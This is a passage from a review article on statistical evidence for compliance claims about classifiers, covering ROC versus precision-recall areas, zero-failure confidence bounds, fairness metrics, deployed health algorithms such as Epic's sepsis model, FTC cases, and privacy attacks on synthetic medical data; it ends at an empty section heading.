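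Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reached a similar conclusion independently. They simulated 10,000 cases with positives and negatives in ratios of 1:99, 1:9 and 1:1. The ROC area stayed constant, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. In one simulation, the same point on the ROC curve gave a precision of 0.87 at 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. They suggest that users who care only about the top of the ranking measure the ROC area up to a false-positive rate of, say, 10%.

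They also describe a case in which the ROC area does mislead. When negatives are added, it stays constant only if they are as hard to classify as the existing ones. If the court's team added 9,900 obviously harmless judgments that the classifier never flags, specificity would rise from 95% to 97.5% and accuracy would also rise to 97.5%, but precision would stay at 15.4%. An auditor should therefore ask where the negative cases came from.

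Van Calster and colleagues cite McDermott's work and agree that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They reject the precision-recall area for medical decisions because it ignores true negatives, but add that no ROC area is high enough to make a model useful. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still repeats the older advice, calling the ROC area potentially deceptive under severe imbalance. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced data, gives the same reason for using the precision-recall area.

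McDermott and colleagues have the better argument about how to choose between models. But neither area is enough to judge a compliance claim, because the court will use one threshold and both areas average over many that it will never use. The useful evidence is the counts of true and false positives and negatives at the chosen threshold, together with the base rate in real use.

### What zero misses can show

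Only 100 cases in the court's large test set count toward sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval for the 90% sensitivity estimate runs from about 83% to 94%, while the interval for specificity is less than one percentage point wide.

Suppose a paper reports that a classifier missed none of 100 identifying judgments. If its true miss rate were *m* and the cases were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰. That is 4.8% for a miss rate of 3%, and 5.3% for a miss rate of 2.9%. The usual 95% confidence level rules out any miss rate that would give this result less than 5% of the time, so it rules out 3% but not 2.9%. For *n* cases with no misses, the upper limit is the value of *m* at which (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule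 when colleagues reported operations with no complications.

| Miss rate to rule out | Positive cases needed with no misses | Positive cases needed with one miss | Random cases needed at a 1% base rate, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 299,500 |

A claim that the classifier misses fewer than 0.1% of identifying judgments therefore requires testing it on nearly 3,000 of them without a single miss. If the court drew judgments at random, it would have to label about 300,000 to find that many. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers. Finding no harmful answers to 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but it doesn't rule out a rate of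 0.57%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how to report such a result. Its evaluation found no false admissions among 20 components. The paper gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the false admission rate and compares it with a tolerance of 20% set in advance. It also warns against reading the result as "no false positives".

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 100 identifying judgments come in groups of ten related disputes, a classifier that handles one well probably handles the others in its group well. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the group size and *r* the correlation within groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 judgments carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from about 3% to nearly 6%.

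Authors also need to say what they counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so the share of harmful responses users would encounter could be from 4 to 20 out of 1,640.

A report of zero failures is only as reliable as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A court that learns of breaches only when someone complains will record few of them. As Kaur points out, even a thorough test with no failures is weak evidence about real use if the test cases don't resemble it.

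Zero false alarms are also easy to overrate. In *PreAct-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 100% precision at the 8% base rate, which implies no false alarms. Even if it was tested on all 500 or so ethical sequences, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.6%. Given its 69% sensitivity, its precision could then be as low as 54% at a 1% base rate.

*The First Positive* gives a more extreme example, a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Its estimated precision is 100% with no false positives among 13,000 people, but falls to 4.9% with one. The 3/*n* limit would give 1.7%, which might lead a doctor to dismiss a true alarm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with what experts already know. For a compliance claim, the 3/*n* limit has the advantage that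 a developer can't improve it by choosing optimistic assumptions.

### Unequal costs and affected groups

Whether a precision of 15.4% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. The court's classifier raises 5.5 false alarms for each identifying judgment it finds. That may be acceptable if a clerk reads every flagged judgment, because the clerk can find 90 of the 100 identifying judgments by reading 585 judgments instead of 10,000. The same precision would be indefensible if each flag led to an arrest.

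Van Calster and colleagues turn this trade-off into a score called net benefit:

net benefit = TP / N − w × FP / N

N is the number of cases, and *w* is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a true one. They illustrate it with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Recommending advanced surgery when the probability is 10% or higher means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so *w* is 1/9. With that weight, the court's classifier has a net benefit of 0.0035, compared with 0 for flagging nothing and −0.10 for flagging everything. If a false alarm does as much harm as a true one does good, *w* is 1 and the classifier's net benefit is −0.04, so the court would do better without it.

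The weight is a value judgment. For the tumour model, clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which means accepting from 19 down to 1.5 false alarms per true case. A legal standard can settle part of this question. Rule R forbids publishing any identifying judgment, so the team can't offset ten breaches against time saved for clerks. A positive net benefit therefore supports the claim that the tool helps, but not that it complies with Rule R.

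The amount of evidence a claim needs also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts out undecided whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, they would need 915 trials without a failure before approving the system. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, they would need 9,204.

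An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 20 of the court's 100 identifying judgments concern asylum seekers, and these account for eight of the ten misses. Overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it is 60% for asylum seekers, who may have the most to lose, and 97.5% for everyone else. As in the smaller test set, 20 cases are too few to estimate that 60% precisely. The 3/*n* rule applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. A developer who claims a miss rate below 0.1% for each of five groups needs about 2,995 positive cases from each group.

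A classifier with equal error rates for two groups can still be less precise for one of them. Suppose the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, but 2% of cases are positive in the first and 0.5% in the second. A harmless case has the same 5% chance of being flagged in either group, but the share of flags that are correct is 27% in the first and 8% in the second. The legal standard determines which comparison matters, so a paper that claims compliance should report the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for every group the standard protects.

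## Deployed systems whose labels or claims missed the target

A test set measures how well a model reproduces the labels in it, even if they are the wrong labels. Once a system is in use, outsiders who obtain its scores can compare them with illness, treatment or whatever else its users care about. If the system is for sale, outsiders can also test it themselves.

### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one hospital's scores, medical records and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims,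 but not their race, to predict their costs the following year. The hospital automatically considered patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme.

At the cutoff for the top 3% of risk scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had worse-controlled illness than white patients with the same score, such as higher blood pressure. The gap arose because the algorithm used health spending as its label for health need. US hospitals and doctors spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore scored Black patients as if they were healthier.

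A fairness test on cost would have missed this, because *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A model that predicts every cost perfectly would give the same score, $8,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would find no error in either group, but one who compared illness at equal scores would find that the Black patients had 25% more chronic conditions. More accurate cost predictions would not close that gap, because it comes from the difference in spending.

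*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. That is true of a check on how well the score predicts cost. But validity theory also covers whether a label measures the concept it stands for, and comparing cost with illness by race would have shown whether this label did. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) want developers to consider such questions when they decide whether to build a system at all.

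To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing the label had a smaller effect. When they trained otherwise identical models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group if the label was total cost and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. The number of conditions is still a proxy, since people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

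The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias, so it is unlikely to have come from one hospital's data. The manufacturer and Obermeyer's team then tried a label that combined cost with health, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%. This test of a new version does not show how many hospitals adopted one. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

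The case has also changed how researchers audit such models. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The later work on racial bias in health data offers a statistical method for comparing labels, and its developers report that 1,024 patients, 3% of their data, were enough to pick the least biased of three. The method can only choose among recorded labels.

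### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical-records software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients for sepsis risk every few minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), but it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group a warning could have helped most.

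Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how sepsis was labeled. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

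Epic responded, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could not reduce missed cases. Michigan's results were not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the pooled AUC at 0.65, although results differed greatly between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

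The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise after a doctor had already suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first order of antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

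| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient. Early predictions also have less data behind them, so copying the clinicians does not explain the whole fall in AUC. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, so perhaps 0.06 of Epic's drop reflects its reliance on what clinicians had done.

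An Epic spokesperson told Becker's, a healthcare news outlet, that other organisations had published on the model's positive effect on patients. Such studies are the right kind of evidence for a claim that a tool helps its users, but their results are mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not get antibiotics to patients sooner. Tarabichi and colleagues reported that patients did receive antibiotics sooner in a 2022 randomised trial of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department, where the warnings also went to pharmacists.

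### The second version of the sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. They set the threshold at each site so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

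| Health system | AUC before sepsis onset | AUC before clinicians acted | Precision per visit | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 21 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and it kept most of its performance score when Wong and colleagues removed predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. It still raised false alarms, and its results still depended on the site. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

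The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic considers scores from the first hour unreliable without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

The label could bias the results in either direction. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore make the patient more likely to be labeled septic, although sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions. If the model rightly flags a patient whom nobody treats, the study counts a false alarm. The label's onset time is also doubtful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*,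 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, the model's median warning came 1.9 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the unit of analysis matters as much as the label. They studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where an untuned copy of the new version ran with its scores hidden from staff. Using each patient's peak score, they got an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alarms for each true one. When they tested at every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each true one. The AUC fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each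 alert, as many hospitals do.

Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Their tuned models may explain part of the difference. Another part could come from Tuttle and colleagues comparing patients at the same hour of their stay, so a model can't raise its AUC just by assigning higher risk soon after arrival, when most sepsis appears.

Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

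### The case against deciding by prediction

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that problems like these are hard to avoid when an institution uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases decisions about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems and checked whether seven objections applied to each.

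One objection to the labels is that institutions rarely record the outcome they care about. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its data show only whom the police arrested. A second objection, which applies even when the label is right, is that predicting an outcome does not show what a decision will achieve. The sickest patients are not necessarily those whom extra nursing would help most, so a model that predicted illness perfectly could still lead a hospital to offer the nursing to the wrong people.

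Wang and colleagues also argue that the people a system is used on often differ from those in its training data, and that nobody can predict many social outcomes well. Technical adjustments do not remove the underlying differences between groups. Letting people contest decisions cancels much of the promised savings, and people can learn to game the inputs. Developers defend these systems as accurate, efficient and fair, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the systems fail by their developers' own standards, and that developers should have to show that using them is justified.

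One reply is that the alternative is usually a human making the same prediction less accurately. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, covering 56 years of research, found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than clinicians' judgement. This is a good argument against returning the decision to an unaided expert, but a weaker answer to the objection about labels, because such comparisons score the human and the formula against the same recorded outcome. If that outcome is cost, for example, a doctor would score worse for noticing that a patient was sicker than her bills suggested.

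Developers can sometimes fix a mismatch between label and target. Relabelling removed most of the measured bias in the health-cost algorithm, and the score from Epic's second version no longer depends mostly on what clinicians have already done. Both fixes came after outsiders had obtained data from systems in use. A better label was available in both cases, but courts have no record of undetected crime that could serve as one.

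*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses German unemployment data to compare two ways of reaching people in need, improving predictions and expanding the capacity to serve them. On this view, prediction is one tool among several, and its value depends on the programme.

Wang and colleagues chose their eight systems for their importance, so the cases cannot show how often predictive systems fail. They do give good reason to put the burden of proof on developers. A developer who claims that a system allocates care by need has to show that the patients it selects need care, not just that it predicts cost well.

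### Product claims before the Federal Trade Commission

US law already places a similar burden on advertisers, who must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against those who don't, and has challenged claims about fairness, accuracy and legal compliance.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
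|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | Its face recognition has "zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth | Final order, January 2025 |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text is 98% accurate | 53% accuracy on general text | Final order, August 2025 |
| accessiBe | Its plug-in makes any website meet accessibility guidelines | Some sites still failed on basic elements | Final order, 2025, with a $1 million payment |

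All three companies settled, so no court tested the allegations.

**IntelliVision** submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that publishes test results for face recognition. The FTC took its evidence from those results, which also put the company outside the top 100 on one error rate, although it claimed to be among the most accurate. The company had trained its software on about 100,000 faces, not the millions it claimed. The FTC voted 5–0 for a final order that bars claims about accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing".

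Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, backed the bias charge in a separate statement but did not want to define unbiased software as software with equal error rates. He reasoned that because IntelliVision had never said what it meant by bias, it had to be able to support any meaning customers could reasonably take from the word.

**Workado** told customers that it had developed its detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. In an independent test on non-academic text, the detector was 53% accurate, barely better than chance.

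**accessiBe** made the most explicit compliance claim of the three. Its advertising promised that any business could comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines and the Americans with Disabilities Act within 48 hours for $490 a year, according to the complaint as quoted by the law firm Fredrikson. The FTC found that the plug-in had failed to make some menus, headings, tables and images accessible. Its order forbids the company from repeating the claim without evidence.

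These orders appear to stand, although the White House, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to lift any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025, the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing service, but that case was about fake reviews that customers could have produced with the tool. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service.

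The FTC polices commerce, so a research paper does not normally fall under these rules, but an advertisement that repeats the paper's score does. What counts as adequate evidence for such a score is still unsettled, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. Reviewers can still ask, as the agency does, whether the authors had evidence for the claim as readers would understand it. If a detector was tested only on student essays and classified 98% of them correctly, the paper can support a claim of 98% accuracy on student essays. If the abstract claims 98% accuracy without mentioning student essays, the authors need a test on other kinds of text. If they call the detector "fair", they need to say which error rates they compared, and between which groups.

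## Experiments on metrics that stand in for a legal standard

Authors can report what they measured precisely and honestly and still draw the wrong legal conclusion. Many papers reduce a legal standard to one number with a threshold and treat a passing score as compliance. Researchers have tested how well such numbers match the law on discrimination, anonymity and erasure.

### The four-fifths rule

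Under the 1978 guidelines, this ratio should be at least 0.8:

ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

The formula ignores how many people applied, so it can mislead in both directions. Suppose a tool passes 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The ratio is 0.70, so the tool fails. But a lottery that picked 17 of these 40 people would also fail about 52% of the time, because one sex would get at least three more places than the other.

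Suppose a tool selects 50% of 100,000 men and 41% of 100,000 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82, so the tool passes the test. Yet the gap between the rates is about 40 times its standard error, far too large to be chance, and the tool would have selected another 9,000 women at the men's rate.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that a US court would not settle either case with this ratio. A claimant has to choose a comparison population, show a disparity with a suitable statistical test, and link it to the employer's practice. The choice of population is open to dispute. If too few women fight fires in Brooklyn, the comparison could be with women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. The paper says that courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, which it describes as a shortcut for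 employment regulators with limited resources.

A significance test is not enough either. With 100,000 people in each group, a gap between 50% and 49.5% would be statistically significant, although few people would call it serious.

Computer scientists also changed the rule when they adopted it. Watkins and colleagues trace the usual "disparate impact" metric to a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, which divides the minority's selection rate by the majority's. The regulation divides by the highest rate, whichever group has it. If 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority pass, the 2015 metric is 1.5 and shows no problem, while the regulation's ratio for the majority is 0.67. Some software corrects this by requiring a value between 0.8 and 1.25. (Watkins and colleagues' own version of that formula has a slip that puts the upper limit at 5.)

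The result also depends on which outcome the developer counts. A tool that accepts 98% of men and 92% of women has a comfortable acceptance-rate ratio of 0.94, but it rejects women at four times the rate of men.

Fairness toolkits, software packages for testing models, have spread the threshold. Six of the seven that Watkins and colleagues examined in February 2022 included 80% as a suggested threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to false-positive rates, which the regulation does not mention. Watkins and colleagues warn that people had downloaded the seven toolkits at least 600,000 times, but more than half of those downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the only one without a suggested threshold. They also found a data scientist who, finding no threshold in Fairlearn, took the 80% figure from another toolkit.

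The rule has lost some of its practical force since the executive order of April 2025. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue their employers, but the rule was never the test a court would apply. A developer who relies on the rule because regulators use it now has less reason to.

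### European law and the choice of comparison

EU law offers no number that settles the matter either. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, whose work Hanson and colleagues cite, did propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for judges. For a tool that flags bank customers, it begins with a simple difference:

disparity = women's share of flagged customers − women's share of unflagged customers

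An analyst calculates this for each group of comparable customers, such as those in the same industry, and then averages the results, weighted by group size.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers with cash businesses, 200 of them women, and 1,000 salaried customers, 800 of them women. It flags 20% of the cash-business customers and 2% of the salaried customers, with the same rate for men and women within each group. Women make up 25% of flagged customers and 53% of the others, so men seem to be at a disadvantage, but the disparity within each group is zero. Whether zero is the right figure depends on whether the bank may lawfully treat cash businesses as riskier, which is a legal question that can't be settled with the statistic.

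### Picking the result that looks fair

A developer who chooses which groups to compare and which metric to use can pick those that show no bias. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to do this. A developer can keep one metric and try different protected attributes until one shows no bias, or keep the attribute and switch metrics. The paper treats the first as a form of p-hacking, which is running many statistical tests and reporting only the convenient ones, and shows that both are possible on real datasets.

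The first method can work even when a tool disadvantages every group tested. Suppose a tool disadvantages ten groups, and a test on each has an 80% chance of detecting the disadvantage. If the tests are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one misses it. The second method doesn't depend on chance. The court classifier described earlier had equal error rates for two groups, but its flags were right 27% of the time in one and 8% in the other. Its developers could report the error rates and leave out the precision.

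Merging groups is a less conspicuous way to improve a fairness score. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) uses the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between groups in sensitivity and in false-positive rate. It ranges from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair). Suppose a hiring tool finds 80% of the qualified applicants in the majority, 50 of 100 in one minority and 270 of 300 (90%) in another, with equal false-positive rates. If the developer treats the groups separately, the score is 0.40. If the developer combines the two minorities, the tool finds 320 of their 400 qualified applicants, or 80%, and the score is 0.

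*One Model Many Scores* lists this choice of grouping and the type of model among the decisions that researchers should vary. It recommends a multiverse analysis, which repeats the evaluation for every combination of reasonable decisions. A reader can then see whether a fair result depends on any one decision.

The choice of dataset also matters. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and later arrests of several thousand defendants in one Florida county, and researchers have since used them to test many fairness methods. In *It's COMPASlicated*, a 2021 critique quoted by Watkins and colleagues, Bao and colleagues object that researchers take the data out of context and then imply that their results bear on how real risk tools should work.

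One reason for caution is that the labels record arrests, not crimes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants reoffend in each of two groups, but police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second. A model that predicted every arrest perfectly would flag 180 people in the first group and 120 in the second. Its equalised odds difference would be 0, even though the same number of people reoffended in each group. The health-cost algorithm had the same problem. A method that improves the score on COMPAS has made errors in predicting arrests more equal between groups in one county, which is far from enough to show that a court could lawfully use it.

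### Distance as a test of anonymity

Most privacy tests of synthetic medical records, as the earlier survey found, measure how closely the records resemble real ones. The usual measure is the distance to the closest record (DCR). For a synthetic record *s*, it is

DCR(s) = the smallest distance between s and any record in the training data

The distance adds up the differences across all columns, such as age, sex and diagnosis. For the test, the developer sets aside some real records before training and calculates their distances to the training data as well. The synthetic dataset usually passes if the 5th percentile of its distances is at least as large as that of the set-aside records. The test is meant to check that synthetic patients are no closer to the training patients than other real patients are.

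Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. A test based on the 5th percentile of distances to real records allows many exceptions. Suppose a hospital generates 10,000 synthetic records, of which 400 are exact copies of real patients' records and the rest are far from any real record. The 5th percentile is the distance of the 500th-closest record, which is not a copy, so the dataset passes.

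*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses a variant that counts the synthetic records closer than the real data's 5th percentile and divides that count by the number expected. Here that would be 400/500, or 0.8, which makes the synthetic data look safer than real data. Some developers also count identical records, which would normally catch these copies, but not if the generator had changed each patient's age by a year.

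Companies have relied on such tests for legal claims. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) examined 12 providers of synthetic data. Eleven claimed to comply with laws such as the GDPR, and five of the 12 did not offer differential privacy, the method that adds calibrated noise.

Ganev and De Cristofaro then attacked the tests, using the exact privacy scores that some products show customers for each generated dataset. A customer can submit a dataset with a guessed record in it, then the same dataset without it, and see from the change in the scores whether the guess matches a real person. Ganev and De Cristofaro extended this idea to recover between 78% and 100% of the outliers, the most unusual people in the training data, across five types of generator and five datasets. They used only synthetic datasets that had passed the tests. The attack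 needs repeated access to both the generator and the scores, so it does not apply to a hospital that publishes one synthetic dataset and does not release the scores.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested that simpler situation. They used membership inference, in which an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, since being in a dataset of HIV patients reveals an infection. For each targeted person, they trained 1,000 generators, half on data that included the person's record, and taught a classifier to tell the two groups' output apart. They then tested the classifier on new synthetic datasets.

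The distance tests did not separate safe synthetic datasets from risky ones. In seven of nine combinations of generator and data, every dataset passed, yet the attack worked on many of the targets, with an AUC above 0.8 for some. In one of the other two combinations, 12% of the datasets failed, but the attack did no better on those than on the ones that passed.

Yao and colleagues had chosen the 100 people who looked most vulnerable for each combination, which could exaggerate the danger. So for one combination they attacked all 1,000 people in the training data. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200. A thousand records is a small training set, and one person usually has less influence on a generator trained on more records.

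A census dataset shows why distance misses the leak. It contained only one person with "Holland-Netherlands" as country of origin. Generators trained on that person's record produced the value in 92% of their datasets, and generators trained without it never did. Anyone who knows of this person and sees the value in a synthetic dataset can tell that the record was used. But country is only one of 15 columns, so it hardly affects the distance, and the synthetic records with that value were not the closest ones to the real person's record.

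For all ten datasets generated by one diffusion model, a newer type of generator, an attacker with full access to the model could identify over 20% of the training records without a false alarm. But each test included only 200 people from outside the training data, so by the 3/*n* rule the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, if one in 100 people the attacker considers was in the training data, a positive result might be right only 12% of the time.

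Yao and colleagues also report no clear correlation between average distance and the attack's success. If greater distance protected people, the correlation would be negative. Their four correlations range from −0.03 to 0.47, but each comes from only ten datasets, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Ganev co-wrote both studies and works at SAS, which sells synthetic data software, so a similar result from another team adds support. In *Neighborhood Watch*, Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026) studied three methods that build each synthetic patient from a real patient's nearest neighbours. One is Avatar, the basis of a commercial product that hospitals use. Another is SMOTE, which caused leakage in the preterm-birth studies when it was used to copy rare cases. Avatar's developers measure privacy by the "hidden rate", the share of patients whose nearest synthetic record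 is not the one made from them.

Lautraite and colleagues ran each generator 200 times to learn where the synthetic versions of each patient tended to fall. They then matched every released record to the patient most likely to be its source. The table gives results for blends of ten neighbours.

| Dataset | Method | Hidden rate | Records linked to the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV patients | Avatar | 86.9% | 29.2% |
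| | SMOTE | 41.8% | 53.8% |
| | Simulant | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| Breast tumours | Avatar | 97.6% | 10.2% |
| | SMOTE | 46.1% | 47.5% |
| | Simulant | 95.6% | 5.3% |

The hidden rate correctly marks SMOTE as the worst method, but it makes Avatar look safer than it is. A rate of 86.9% suggests that someone could find about 13% of the HIV patients by looking for the nearest record, but the attack linked more than twice that share. On the tumour data, Avatar has a better hidden rate than Simulant but twice as many correct links.

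This attacker has the entire original dataset, which Lautraite and colleagues say hardly corresponds to real life, and they offer the attack as a benchmark. A second attack needs only the synthetic data and the method's settings. It applies when Avatar blends two neighbours, as it did in two published releases of data on multiple sclerosis patients. Each synthetic record then lies on a line between two real people's records, so a point where two such lines cross is likely to be a real person's record. Lautraite and colleagues reconstructed a significant part of the tumour dataset this way.

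### What an attack shows about the law

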